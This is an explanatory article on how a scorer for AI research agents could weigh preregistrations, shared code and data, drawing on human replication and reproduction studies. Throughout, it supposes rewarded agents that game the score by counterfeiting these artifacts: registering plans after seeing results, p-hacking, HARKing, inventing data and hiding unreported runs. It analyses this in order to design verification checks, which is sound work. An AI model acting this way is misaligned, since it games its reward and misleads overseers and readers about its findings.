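# Checking preregistration, open code and open data before they count in the score of a research agent

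## The three artifacts, and why a score for research agents would use them

Researchers adopt preregistration, open code and open data so that other people can check their findings. A preregistration is a time-stamped record of a study's hypotheses and methods, meant to be made before anyone knows the results. Open code means that outsiders can get the programs that turned the raw data into the reported numbers, and open data means that they can get the data. In 2013 the Center for Open Science, an American non-profit, proposed that journals award badges to articles for practices of this kind, according to *Consistent and Precise Description of Research Outputs Could Improve Implementation*. Since then, readers have treated the practices as signs of careful work.

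These signs have a new use in scoring research agents, which are AI systems that plan studies, run them and write up the results with little or no human help. A developer who trains such an agent, or a platform that ranks agents' papers, needs a score for each paper soon after it arrives, before anyone has tried to repeat the study. The scorer has the manuscript and the artifacts that came with it: a preregistration, a code package, a dataset and perhaps a log of the runs. A link to a preregistration is a cue, meaning a visible property of a paper that correlates with the finding holding up. Counting cues takes almost no effort, but it rewards the agent for producing them, including counterfeits, which look like the genuine practice but lack what made it informative.

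### Replication and its price

Ideally, the score would reward replication, which means testing a published claim again with newly collected data. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, also count tests on existing data that the original study did not use. Few other events provide as much evidence about a claim as a replication. Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues (2026), in *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence*, cite an estimate from a large psychology project that a successful replication raised the median probability that a hypothesis was true from 56% to 98%, and a failed one lowered it to 6%. But Tyner and colleagues point out that a wrong interpretation can still replicate if the original study and its replication share a confound or a faulty measure.

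Replication is slow. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers and completed 50 of the experiments, as they report in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*. The process took 197 weeks on average, including 90 for the experimental work. They could not design a repeat of any of the 193 experiments without asking the original authors for more detail. The project had budgeted $25,000 to $35,000 per study but spent closer to $40,000, according to Grens in *Reproducibility Initiative Shrinks*.

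Replications that use mice or cell lines are among the slowest. Even when new data are easy to collect, the replication often has to be much larger than the original study, because published effects tend to be inflated. Holzmeister and colleagues recommend making the replication large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect half to two-thirds the size of the original. If the original result only just reached significance, that takes six to ten times as many participants as the original study had.

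Agents work much faster. The system in *ScientistTwo* (2026) completed a full research cycle in two to three days at an average cost of $3,765, on 33 problems drawn from papers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Working without a break, it would finish about 460 to 690 papers in 197 weeks. The fields differ too much for a close comparison, but a reward cannot guide everyday training if it arrives after the agent has finished hundreds more papers, and $40,000 is about ten times the cost of producing the paper.

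A score can still use replication for selected papers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, judges the return on a replication by four things: the chance that it overturns the finding, the attention the finding would otherwise receive, the share of that attention a failed replication would prevent, and the cost relative to a new study. Those criteria favour prominent claims, so the rest of an agent's output needs a quicker measure.

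### One study followed through its artifacts

As an example, suppose an agent tests whether online shoppers pick drinks with less sugar when the labels give sugar in teaspoons instead of grams. It recruits 600 adults through a survey panel, randomly shows each of them one of the two labels, and records which drink each person picks.

Before recruiting anyone, the agent deposits a preregistration in a public registry, which stamps it with the date. The preregistration includes an analysis plan, which describes how the agent will process and test the data. In this plan, the outcome is grams of sugar in the chosen drink. The agent will exclude anyone who finishes in under 60 seconds and compare the two groups' averages with one statistical test at the 5% level.

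In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz adopts a strict definition from the literature, under which the record must be "demonstrably created without access to the data that will be analyzed". He also quotes a standard under which the ideal plan is specific, precise and exhaustive. A specific plan describes every step from hypothesis to final report. A precise plan allows only one reading of each step, so the 60-second rule is precise enough but "we will exclude careless participants" is not. An exhaustive plan rules out any steps it doesn't list, such as adding a second outcome measure in the label study.

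The agent could go further and write a registered report, which means sending the plan to a journal before collecting data. Reviewers would criticise the design, and the journal would accept the paper before the results were known. Acceptance would then not depend on whether the study found that teaspoons work, and the journal, as an outside party, would hold a copy of the plan from a known date.

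After the study, the agent shares its code and data. The code is the script that reads the panel's file, applies the 60-second rule, runs the test and prints the results table. The data are a file with one row per participant and a description of what each column means.

The Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines, a policy framework for journals and funders, dropped the term "preregistration" in their 2025 version and now treat study registration, study protocol and analysis plan separately. *Consistent and Precise Description of Research Outputs Could Improve Implementation* explains that people had used the word for different documents created at different times. The same article mentions evidence that raters could not reliably judge adherence to the 2015 guidelines. Raters would likely have the same difficulty with a score that awards points for "preregistered: yes".

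The 2025 guidelines also grade each practice on three levels, set out in the Center for Open Science's *New Preprint Introduces Major Update to the TOP Guidelines*. For the data of the label study they would look like this:

- Level 1, disclosed: the paper states whether the data are available, and where.
- Level 2, shared and cited: the paper cites a deposit in a trusted repository.
- Level 3, certified: a party independent of the authors has confirmed that the deposit exists and has proper documentation.

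A score that counts links reaches only Level 2 of the guidelines, and the agent controls everything up to that level. A verified feature is a property that enters the score only after a check the agent does not control. Level 3 is the nearest equivalent in the guidelines. The Center for Open Science lists two further practices, both carried out by an independent party. In one, the party confirms that the final report matches the registration, protocol and analysis plan and acknowledges any deviations. In the other, it confirms that the shared data and code reproduce the reported results.

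### Replication is not reproduction

That last practice is reproduction, which is easily confused with replication. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as getting the same result from the same analysis on the same data. Reproducing the label study means running the agent's script on the 600 rows and looking for the same difference in grams, while replicating it means repeating the study with new shoppers.

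Holzmeister and colleagues distinguish three forms of reproduction. Computational reproduction uses the original data and code. In a "recreate" reproduction, the analyst lacks the code, the dataset or both, and rebuilds the result from the paper's description and the same data sources. Robustness tests apply other reasonable analyses to the same data, such as a 90-second cut-off instead of a 60-second one. None of the three uses data from new shoppers, so any bias in the original sample remains.

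Most of the evidence on shared code and data concerns reproduction and is of little help in judging whether a claim would hold up in new data. Results from a dataset that an agent made up can reproduce exactly. A failed reproduction also doesn't prove that the claim is wrong. According to Holzmeister and colleagues, it remains unclear whether such failures distort reported effects in a particular direction or behave more like random measurement error. A failure does show that the submitted package does not support the number in the paper, and a scorer can learn that within hours of submission.

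### P-hacking and HARKing

If the planned test on the 600 shoppers shows no difference between the labels, the agent could switch the outcome to whether people picked a sugar-free drink. It could also raise the time cut-off, add age as a control, or leave out the fruit juices, and then report whichever version is significant at the 5% level. Readers would see only that test, not the others the agent tried. Trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives statistical significance is called p-hacking. Holzmeister and colleagues note that human researchers do it with or without intent.

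The damage depends on how many. If there is no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive in k independent tests is

1 − (1 − α)^k

where α is the significance threshold, the probability that a single test comes out significant although nothing is there, and k is the number of tests. One test correctly stays non-significant with probability 1 − α. All k of them do so with probability (1 − α)^k, and the remainder is the chance that at least one misleads. The agent's variants all reuse the same 600 people, so their results tend to move together, and the true chance usually lies below the formula's value. It still exceeds α and tends to rise as the agent tries more variants. The reader of the paper, who knows α and has no way of knowing k, will take the risk to be α.

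*HARKing* (Kerr, 1998) defined "hypothesizing after the results are known" as presenting a hypothesis that came from the results as if it had come before them. FORRT's open-science glossary entry, *HARKing*, gives a typical case in which a researcher analyses subgroups, finds an effect in one of them, and writes an introduction with a hypothesis to match. In the label study, the agent might find that teaspoons worked only for people under 30, and then open the paper with a theory of why young shoppers think in teaspoons. Like p-hacking, in which the agent changes the analysis until the result fits the hypothesis, HARKing conceals how many chances the agent had to find something.

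Researchers disagree about how much harm HARKing does. Kerr left open whether its harms outweigh its benefits, though he suspected that they do. *The Costs of HARKing*, a later critique, concludes that it is premature to blame the practice for low replication rates, partly because Kerr's list of harms doesn't account for peer review and public access to research materials and data. That defence is weaker for agents because it relies on readers being able to inspect genuine materials, and materials from an agent that is being rewarded may not be genuine.

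### How much a cue tells

The likelihood ratio measures the value of a cue. It is the rate at which the cue appears among claims that replicate, divided by the rate among claims that do not. Multiplying the prior odds that a claim replicates by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the cue.

In a hypothetical set of 200 claims, half replicate, which is near the average in large replication projects. A preregistration link appears with 60% of the claims that replicate and 30% of those that do not, a ratio of 2. (These two percentages are made up.) Of the 90 claims with a link, 60 replicate, so seeing the link raises the probability of replication from 50% to 67%. Of the 110 claims without one, 40 replicate, so not seeing a link lowers the probability to 36%.

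If agents learn that the link earns points, they attach one to papers that would otherwise have had none, and nothing else about the studies changes.

| Papers that lacked the link and now carry an imitation | Replicating claims with a link (of 100) | Non-replicating claims with a link (of 100) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of replication, given a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 30 | 2 | 67% |
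| Half | 80 | 65 | 1.23 | 55% |
| All | 100 | 100 | 1 | 50% |

In the bottom row, the ratio has fallen to 1 and the probability is back at 50%, where it stood before anyone looked. The claims are no worse, but every paper now gets full marks for transparency, so the scorer can no longer tell them apart. Most of the information is already lost halfway to that point.

A check helps to the extent that it makes the two middle columns differ again. To do that, it has to fail a larger share of the claims that will not replicate than of the claims that will. If every paper passes, the check is useless for the same reason that a link is useless when every paper includes one.

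### Why agents make it worse

People can fake these artifacts too, but the work involved helps deter many of them. Writing a detailed plan, or turning a folder of half-finished scripts into a documented repository, takes a person days, and someone who does not intend to follow the plan has little reason to spend them.

For an agent, the same work takes minutes. *AI-Supervisor* (2026) estimates that evaluation, paper writing and review together take 20 to 30 calls to a language model and cost $1 to $2. A preregistration is shorter than a paper, so a handful of calls should be enough. Revision is also cheap. The agent in *AppliedScientist* (2026) took a paper through five rounds of reviewer feedback, including new experiments, in about nine hours and for about $65. Even with models from 2024, an early version of The AI Scientist produced papers for about $10 to $15 each, according to *Towards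 End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026).

Experiments, however, still take a lot of computing and time. In *MatHarness* (2026), a system for computational materials science, the language model cost at most a few tens of dollars over a project that used about 970 hours of GPU time. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes about ten weeks of work, of which roughly 90% was spent waiting in queues or training models and only the remaining 10% was active work by the agent. The paper does not claim that this was cheaper than a human researcher, and a person supervised the agent for one to two hours a day during active phases.

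These figures suggest that an agent could be tempted to write its plan after seeing the results. A genuine plan can oblige it to report a null result after hundreds of hours of computing, while a plan written afterwards to fit the results costs about a dollar and carries no such risk. The work of writing a fake plan deters people to some degree, but an agent can do it with almost no effort. Bad habits also spread among researchers one person at a time, whereas a single trained model can run as thousands of copies. If training has taught the model to attach the cue, every copy will do so from the first day.

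A scorer who wants verified features instead of cues can start by checking when the plan was written, because a plan written after the results restricts nothing. The scorer then checks whether the plan left the agent room to choose and whether the paper followed it. Next, the scorer runs the code and compares the output with the reported numbers. The data need a separate check, since genuine code can also run on invented data. The scorer then looks for unreported runs. The plan, code and data may all be genuine for the study on drink labels, but the agent may have run nineteen other studies that it never submitted. After these checks, the scorer can combine the results into a score.

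## What the presence of an artifact tells about a study by human researchers

Before agents are scored on preregistrations, open code and open data, a scorer needs to know how informative these artifacts are when nobody produces them to raise a score. The evidence comes from papers by human researchers, for whom the artifacts were mostly optional.

Preregistration, open data and open code were rare in psychology articles from 2022. *Prevalence of Transparent Research Practices in Psychology* (Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues, 2024) examined two random samples of 200 empirical articles from that year, one from all psychology journals and one from the 50 with the highest impact factors. In the first sample, 7% of the articles had a preregistration that the coders could open, 14% had raw data and 8.5% had analysis scripts. In the second, the shares were 14%, 16% and 14%. For articles from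 2014 to 2017, the same group had found about 2%, 2% and 1%.

When few papers have an artifact, its absence is almost uninformative. Suppose that a preregistration link is twice as common among claims that replicate, as in the earlier example, but that only 7% of papers have one. If half of all claims replicate, a claim with a link still has a 67% chance of replicating, while a claim without one has a 49% chance, because nearly all the claims that replicate lack a link too.

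Hardwicke and colleagues also tried to open the preregistrations. Across the two samples, 49 articles stated that the research was preregistered. For 8 of them, about one in six, the coders could not reach the preregistration because the link was broken or the instructions were unclear. The coders did not go on to check whether the remaining plans were complete or whether the researchers had followed them.

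### Selection and constraint

Preregistered findings could replicate more often because of selection or constraint. With selection, careful researchers may be more likely to preregister, and their findings would hold up better with or without a plan. With constraint, having a plan may keep researchers from p-hacking, so the same person produces sounder findings than they would without one. Both can apply to code and data. Well-organized people may be more willing to share their files, and researchers may check a script again if they expect strangers to read it.

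Preregistered claims can replicate more often than others even if preregistration changes nothing about anyone's work. In an invented example, careful researchers run 100 studies and careless researchers run another 100. The careful researchers' claims replicate 70% of the time, and the careless researchers' claims 30% of the time. If 60 of the careful researchers' studies and 20 of the careless researchers' studies are preregistered, 42 + 6 = 48 of the 80 preregistered claims replicate, or 60%, compared with 43% of the rest.

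Suppose instead that all researchers are equally careful and that a plan raises the chance of replication from 50% to 60%. As before, 60% of the preregistered claims will replicate. The replication rates in the two cases will differ only when a reward leads everyone to submit a plan.

| Source of the correlation | Preregistered claims that replicate now | If every study has a genuine plan | If every study has a counterfeit plan |
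|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Constraint only | 60% | 60% | 50% |

Once careless researchers preregister too, a preregistration no longer indicates a careful researcher. This is true of a rewarded agent from the start, because it attaches a plan for the points however careful its work is. The plan can still constrain the agent's work, but only if it is genuine. Even a genuine plan doesn't help the scorer rank papers that all have one, though it makes the whole set somewhat better.

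The available studies measured correlations and seldom tried to separate the two causes. Some of their details help to do so.

### How often shared data and code reproduce the results

The broadest evidence on shared files comes from SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to develop automated measures of confidence in research claims. For the programme, Miske and colleagues drew a stratified random sample of 600 papers published from 2009 to 2018 in 62 social and behavioural science journals. They searched each paper and the web for data and code, and emailed the authors if anything was missing.

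The team obtained the authors' data for 146 papers (24.3%) and also had the code for 122 of these. They had neither data nor code for 430 papers. For 37 papers, the authors' dataset was unavailable, but the team could get its sources, such as a public survey, and try to rebuild it.

Analysts then tried to reproduce 553 claims from 145 papers. A claim counted as precisely reproducible if every statistical outcome they checked, which could include the sample size, the coefficient and the p-value, matched the original report. It counted as approximately reproducible if at least one outcome differed but all were within 15% of the original, or within 0.05 for p-values. Miske and colleagues weighted the claims so that each paper counted once, which is why the numbers of papers below have decimals.

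| What the analysts had | Papers | Precisely reproducible | At least approximately reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' data and code | 83.2 | 75.0% | 88.1% |
| Authors' data only | 22.1 | 43.2% | 72.9% |
| Dataset rebuilt from its sources | 39.7 | 11.0% | 38.1% |

The middle row covers only 22 papers, and its 95% confidence interval for precise reproduction is 25.5% to 63.0%. The difference between the top and bottom rows is far too large to be due to chance.

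Much of that difference probably has nothing to do with how careful the authors were. An analyst who has the script can see every exclusion and recoded variable. Without it, the analyst has to work out the steps from the methods section, and a wrong guess looks the same as an error by the authors. Rebuilding the dataset requires more guesses. Miske and colleagues list analyst error, incomplete descriptions and slightly different data among the reasons why a sound result may fail to reproduce. Shared code makes the check easier, whatever the quality of the work, and would do the same for an agent's paper.

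Even among papers with both data and code, a quarter did not reproduce precisely and about an eighth did not reproduce even approximately. A score that counts links would give all of them full marks. The test was also lenient, because when several teams had tried to reproduce the same claim, Miske and colleagues kept the attempt closest to the original.

The overall reproduction rate depends on how one counts papers without data. Analysts at least approximately reproduced 72% of the papers they could assess, but only 17.5% of the full sample. Miske and colleagues point out that results without available data may be accurate, but that readers can't know. A scorer could be stricter with an agent, because it has all its own files and a former colleague will seldom have lost them.

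### Fields and journal policies

Papers with available data also differed from the rest by field. The team obtained data for 54.1% of the political science papers and 39.2% of the economics papers, but for only 14.5% in the other four fields combined. Among papers that analysts could try to reproduce, precise reproduction rates were also higher in political science (65.1%) and economics (67.2%) than in the other fields (38.2%). Any comparison between papers with and without artifacts is therefore partly a comparison between fields, which differ in training, typical data and the complexity of their analyses.

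Journal policy varies strongly by field. In 2018, 77.8% of the economics and political science journals in the sample required data sharing or code sharing, or checked reproducibility themselves before publication, compared with 6.8% of the other journals. Because so few journals break this pattern, the sample can't show whether an effect comes from the field or the policy.

Journal policies help somewhat to separate selection from constraint, because a journal that requires data receives it from careless authors as well as careful ones. If shared packages reproduced well only because careful people volunteered them, compulsory sharing should have lowered the rate of reproduction. In an exploratory analysis, Miske and colleagues instead found higher rates of precise reproduction at journals with sharing policies. The rate was 70.5% for journals that required data, 71.9% for those that required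 data and code, and 65.0% for those that also ran checks, compared with 40.3% for journals with no such policy.

This weakly favours constraint. Miske and colleagues call the evidence "only suggestive" (p = 0.023), and careful authors may be more willing to submit to journals with strict policies. In journals without a policy, data were available for only 16.0% of papers, so analysts probably had to rebuild datasets more often, which lowers the rate in any field. Only two of the 62 journals (3.2%) ran their own checks in 2018, so the slightly lower figure for those journals means little.

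Data sharing became more common between 2009 and 2018, with a correlation of 0.16 between a paper's year and the availability of its data. If the early sharers were unusually careful and less careful researchers joined them later, reproduction rates among the assessed papers should have fallen. They stayed almost level, with a correlation of −0.04 between year and precise reproduction. However, the confidence interval runs from −0.21 to 0.16, so a moderate decline could have gone undetected.

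By mid-2025, 51.6% of the same journals required authors to share their data, up from 27.4% in 2018. A dataset shared because a journal required it is weaker evidence about the author than one shared voluntarily, so the selection effect is probably weakening for human researchers too.

### Whether artifacts go together with replication

There is much less evidence about replication, which is what ultimately matters for scoring. The SCORE programme also included a large replication study, in which Tyner and colleagues tested 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. By their main criterion, a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original, 151 claims (55.1%) replicated. With each paper counted once, the rate was 49.3%. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

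Tyner and colleagues state that they did not explore correlations with replication outcomes. Their study therefore gives a scorer a base rate of replication of about one half, but no likelihood ratio for preregistration, shared code or shared data. The sample would not have been well suited to estimating one for preregistration, because if about 2% of the papers were preregistered, as in psychology between 2014 and 2017, that would be only about three of the 164. The best-known attempt to show high replication rates for preregistered work, by Protzko and colleagues, ended in a retraction.

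Abatayo and colleagues, in *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, combined the SCORE results and compared measures of repeatability, which include replication and reproduction, with other possible indicators of credibility. The median correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.08, with a range from 0.01 to 0.55. Human and machine predictions of replication had a somewhat higher median correlation, 0.23.

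The median correlation of 0.08 covers a mixed group of indicators, so it is not an estimate for preregistration or sharing specifically, but it suggests how weak such signs tend to be. If half of all claims replicate and half have the sign, a correlation of 0.08 means that 54% of claims with the sign replicate, compared with 46% of those without it, which gives a likelihood ratio of 54/46, or 1.17. The ratio of 2 in the earlier invented example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.30.

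Noise in the replications may hide part of the true relation. Tyner and colleagues judged replication success by thirteen methods, which gave success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. In a numerical study based on the SCORE data, López-Nicolás (2026, *Evaluation of replication success*) found that one original study and one replication often hold too little information for a firm verdict. If a fifth of the verdicts were wrong in each direction, a true correlation of 0.13 would appear as 0.08. Even after correcting for this error, the artifacts would be only a weak sign of replication success.

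Comparing fields also gives little reason to treat data sharing as a sign that a study will replicate. Abatayo and colleagues report that education had the highest replication rate of the six fields (63%) and the lowest reproduction rate (25%), while economics had the lowest replication rate (43%) and nearly the highest reproduction rate (70%). Education also had the least available data, at 2.9% of papers. Only 13 education papers went through a replication, so the order of the fields could easily change with a larger sample. Still, if data sharing and replication were strongly linked, the field that shares the least data would be unlikely to have the highest replication rate.

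The Center for Open Science concludes in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, based on the work of Abatayo and colleagues, that broadly applicable shortcuts to establishing validity and reliability are unlikely to exist. Counting a study's links to preregistrations, code and data instead of replicating it would be such a shortcut.

### Artifact present, check passed

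The SCORE papers are now eight to seventeen years old. For recent work, the most detailed evidence concerns *Psychological Science*, a leading journal in its field. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes a project by the Institute for Replication, which organizes independent reproductions. Sixty-seven teams reported on 64 articles from 2024 and 2025, about 44% of those eligible. The teams recorded which artifacts were available and then used them.

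In the table below, all percentages are shares of the 67 reports. Some of them follow from counts that Brodeur and colleagues give.

| Artifact | Present | Check | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | 74.6% | The article does not deviate from the plan | 11.9% |
| Preregistration | 74.6% | The article does not deviate, or discloses at least one deviation | 49.3% |
| Final analysis dataset | 74.6% (complete) | The results fully reproduce from the final dataset | 58.2% |
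| Raw data | 46.3% (complete) | The results fully reproduce from the raw data | 28.4% |
| README file | 67.2% | The team finds the file clear | 23.9% |

Fifty of the reports covered an article with at least one preregistered study. The team found a deviation from the plan in 42 of them (84%), and in 17 of those 42 (40.5%), the article disclosed none of its deviations. The most common deviations were in the design or the scope of reporting, followed by changes in estimation or modelling.

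Deviating from a plan can be the right decision, for instance when a measuring device fails or the planned model doesn't suit the data. Readers can judge the decision if they know about it. A score with a single checkbox for preregistration would give the same credit to the 8 articles that kept to their plans, the 25 that disclosed at least one deviation and the 17 that disclosed none of their deviations.

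More than 90% of the plans specified the hypotheses, the primary outcome, the main predictor, the statistical model, the sample size or power calculation, and the criteria for including participants. Only a little more than half specified control variables, and fewer than half described data cleaning. A minority covered robustness checks or subgroup analyses, and fewer than 10% specified a correction for testing several hypotheses. Under many of these plans, researchers could have made important choices after seeing the data without deviating from anything they had written.

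These results weaken the argument that preregistration constrains researchers. A plan that does not specify how to clean the data leaves that choice open, and if authors can abandon a plan without saying so, it constrains them only when someone compares it with the paper. In this project, that comparison came after publication. *Psychological Science* has a reputation to protect, and its authors knew that outsiders could look up their plans. An agent would have even less reason to keep to its plan if the score recorded only that a plan existed.

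*Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?* (2020) questions whether even a faithful comparison helps. It argues that preregistration provides only "historical transparency", a view of what the researchers had planned. Readers might judge a claim just as well from what the researchers disclose about the finished study. In the drink-label study, anyone with the 600 rows could test whether the result survives a 90-second cut-off, regardless of the plan. But this works only for choices that are visible in the shared files. If the agent measured five outcomes and shared one, a genuine plan might reveal the other four, but the data would not.

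The results for code and data also depend on where the check begins. Starting from the articles' final datasets, the teams fully reproduced 58.2% of the articles, partly reproduced 32.8% and failed to reproduce 9.0%. Starting from the raw data, they fully reproduced 28.4%, partly reproduced 34.3% and failed to reproduce 37.3%. Complete scripts were also available more often for the analysis (70.1% of the articles) than for the data cleaning that precedes it (46.3%).

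Data cleaning offers many of the opportunities for p-hacking. If the agent in the drink-label study chose its time cut-off to get a significant result and shares only the remaining rows, its script will still reproduce the published number. A scorer who starts from the panel's original file can at least see how many people the agent excluded and try another cut-off.

Sharing also did not keep errors out of the articles. In about 63% of cases, the teams found a mistake in the code or a problem in how the article reported its statistics. Coding errors affected 43.3% of the articles, and reporting or documentation problems affected 32.8%. Among the flagged articles, 23.8% had problems with filtering data or constructing the sample, and the same share had code that would not run because of missing files or other technical faults.

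Brodeur and colleagues classify 59.5% of the flagged articles as having only minor issues. The other 40.5%, about a quarter of all the articles, had at least one problem that could affect an estimate, its significance or its interpretation. Nobody can compare these rates with those of articles whose authors shared nothing, because their code isn't available to inspect. Sharing may have led authors to make fewer mistakes, but they still made many.

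Some teams suspected that the package had changed after publication. Most of the materials were on the Open Science Framework, where owners can edit files in standard project storage unless they have archived them. Brodeur and colleagues recommend repositories that keep permanent versions, such as Zenodo or Harvard Dataverse. A scoring platform can avoid the problem by copying the files at submission and running every check on that copy.

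### What a README adds

A README is a text file that explains what the other files in a package are and how to run them. Of the 67 packages, 16 had a README that the teams judged clear, 29 had one they judged unclear, and 22 had none. Of the packages with a clear README, 87.5% were fully reproducible from the final dataset, compared with 48.3% of those with an unclear README and 50.0% of those with none.

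Altogether, 39 packages were fully reproducible and 28 were not. A README of any kind came with 28 of the 39 (72%) and 17 of the 28 (61%). That gives a likelihood ratio of 1.18 for full reproducibility, so the mere presence of a README was nearly useless as evidence. A clear README came with 14 of the 39 (36%) and 2 of the 28 (7%), a ratio of 5, so judging the README's quality was quite informative.

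Brodeur and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the result, because the groups are small and a clear README may simply be a sign of someone who also codes well and keeps data in order. The ratio of 5 is fragile, since it would drop to 2.4 if two of the 14 successes had been failures. The same people also judged the READMEs and tried to run the packages, so a team whose reproduction had just worked may have found the instructions clearer than a team that had spent days on missing files.

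A README can help directly by showing the analyst which script to run first, and that benefit would carry over to an agent. A clear README is also a sign of an orderly researcher, but that link would not hold for an agent, because a language model can write a clear README for a package that doesn't work. If a scorer gave points for clarity, the ratio of 5 would probably shrink towards 1, as it would for any quality that the agent can produce without improving the code.

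### Registered reports and positive results

Registered reports offer better evidence of constraint because an outside party, the journal, accepts the paper before the results come in, so the researchers gain little by p-hacking. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

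The figure of 96% is too high to be a complete record of honest tests. Without p-hacking or selective publication, the expected share of positive results is

π × power + (1 − π) × α

where π is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, power is the probability that a study detects an effect that exists, and α is the significance threshold. Even if every hypothesis were true, the share could not exceed the power, so psychologists would need an average power of 96%. Scheel, in *Positive result rates in psychology*, notes that power in the field is notoriously low and that the two findings are therefore at odds. Many negative results must have gone unpublished or turned into positive ones along the way.

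Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports plausibly reduce publication bias, false positives or both. Selection could also explain some of the gap, because researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt or for replications of famous findings that they expect to fail. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, notes that there had been relatively little evidence on whether the format works as intended, and so built a database of registered reports and closely matched ordinary papers. Scheel and colleagues' result does not automatically extend to ordinary preregistration, which leaves the journal free to reject a paper because of its results. Researchers still disagree about whether ordinary preregistration lowers the share of positive results.

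Fewer positive results also don't necessarily mean more replication. Projects like SCORE start from positive claims, so the replication rate depends on the share of those claims that are true. That share can fall even as the number of positive results falls, as the following invented figures show. The p-hacking row assumes ten independent attempts per hypothesis, which raise the false-positive rate from 5% to 40%. For simplicity, it also assumes that power is unchanged.

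| Literature | True hypotheses among those tested | Power | False-positive rate | Positive results | True claims among the positive results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest testing | 50% | 80% | 5% | 42.5% | 94% |
| P-hacking | 50% | 80% | 40% | 60% | 67% |
| Honest testing of long shots | 10% | 80% | 5% | 12.5% | 64% |
| Honest testing with small samples | 50% | 30% | 5% | 17.5% | 86% |

If researchers stop p-hacking, they move from the second row to the first. They report fewer positive results, and a larger share of those results are true. Supporters of registered reports hope this has happened. But researchers who start testing unlikely hypotheses move from the first row to the third, where positive results are even rarer and only 64% of them are true, a slightly smaller share than in the p-hacked literature.

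The comparison by Scheel and colleagues can't show which of these changes took place, because it counts positive results and doesn't test whether the claims hold in new data. Rewarding null results on the basis of this finding would also be a mistake, since an agent could produce them by testing implausible hypotheses or recruiting too few people to detect an effect.

### What could carry over to a rewarded agent

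This evidence fits the claim that only constraint carries over from human researchers to agents, but some forms of constraint depend on human motives. A researcher who shares a script may tidy it up for fear of embarrassment, and one who has announced a plan may feel bound by it. There is no reason to count on either motive in an agent. Other forms of constraint are more likely to carry over. Writing a plan before recruiting can prompt an agent to calculate the sample size it needs, and a rule enforced by an outside party applies to agents as it does to people.

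Registered reports are an example of such a rule. They restrict authors mainly through the journal's promise to publish whatever the result, which would work even on authors who didn't care about good practice. Before an agent collects any data, a platform could similarly fix how much the study can earn. Ordinary preregistration isn't enforced this way, which may help explain why most authors in *Psychological Science* departed from their plans. The plan's content matters too. In an earlier comparison of economics trials, also led by Brodeur, p-hacking was less common in trials with a detailed analysis plan, while registration alone made little difference.

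The second qualification is that artifacts can again distinguish careful agents from careless ones once the score depends on passing a check. Economists describe a signal as informative when it is harder to send for those who lack the quality it signals. A careless agent can provide a link as easily as a careful one, so a link can't separate them. Full reproduction from raw data takes a careful agent almost no extra work, because its pipeline already runs from the first file to the last table. An agent that adjusted numbers by hand or lost track of its exclusions has to repair the work or construct an imitation of it.

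How well a check sorts agents depends on how hard the artifact is to fake. A README takes almost no effort, while a pipeline that has to run on a machine the agent doesn't control takes more, though an agent willing to invent the raw data could still pass. The human studies can't show how much effort faking would take an agent, because few of the researchers in them had any reason to try. A scorer also can't simply reuse the likelihood ratios from these studies, because they describe researchers who chose to share or preregister under the rules of their own journals. Ratios for agents would have to come from agents' papers, some of which have been replicated.

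## Checking that the plan was made before the results were known

A preregistration restricts an agent only if the agent wrote it before seeing the results. In the drink-label study, the agent could first recruit the 600 shoppers and find that teaspoon labels did not change the average grams of sugar but led more people to pick a sugar-free drink. It could then write a plan with sugar-free choices as the outcome, register it on Monday and submit the paper on Friday. The registry would show a genuine date, and the paper would match the plan perfectly because the agent already knew the results when it wrote the plan.

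In *How to Crack Pre-registration*, Yamada (2018) named this practice "pre-registering after the results are known", or PARKing. A researcher with a finished manuscript can do it by registering the introduction and methods sections. According to Yamada, fabricating data is easier, but institutions punish it as clear misconduct, while PARKing only stretches ordinary research habits and carries little risk. Yamada concluded that journals and reviewers had no way to detect PARKing. Even shared raw data don't expose it, because anyone can change a file's date by resetting the computer's clock.

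In *Questionable research practices following pre-registration*, Ikeda, Xu and colleagues (2019) subverted their own preregistered study, using eight questionable practices to get statistically meaningful support for an ad hoc hypothesis. This shows that preregistration can fail to stop determined researchers, but it doesn't measure how often researchers try to get around it.

Yamada expected well-funded laboratories to find such methods easiest, because discarding experiments that didn't work is expensive. It is still expensive for an agent that has to pay 600 shoppers, but not for one that only questions a language model. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, notes that running another version of such an experiment takes seconds and costs pennies. In a simulation, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of a test for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards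 a number mentioned beforehand. Depending on the version, the language models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. An agent could run all 2,430 versions, register the one it liked and leave the others out of the paper.

### How often people register late

Nobody has a good estimate of how many researchers write their plans after seeing the results. The nearest base rate comes from clinical trials, because they have a clear registration deadline. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, an international committee of medical journal editors announced in 2004 that it would consider only trials registered before the first participant enrolled. Investigators who missed that deadline had the opportunity to see results before registering, but missing it doesn't prove that they did.

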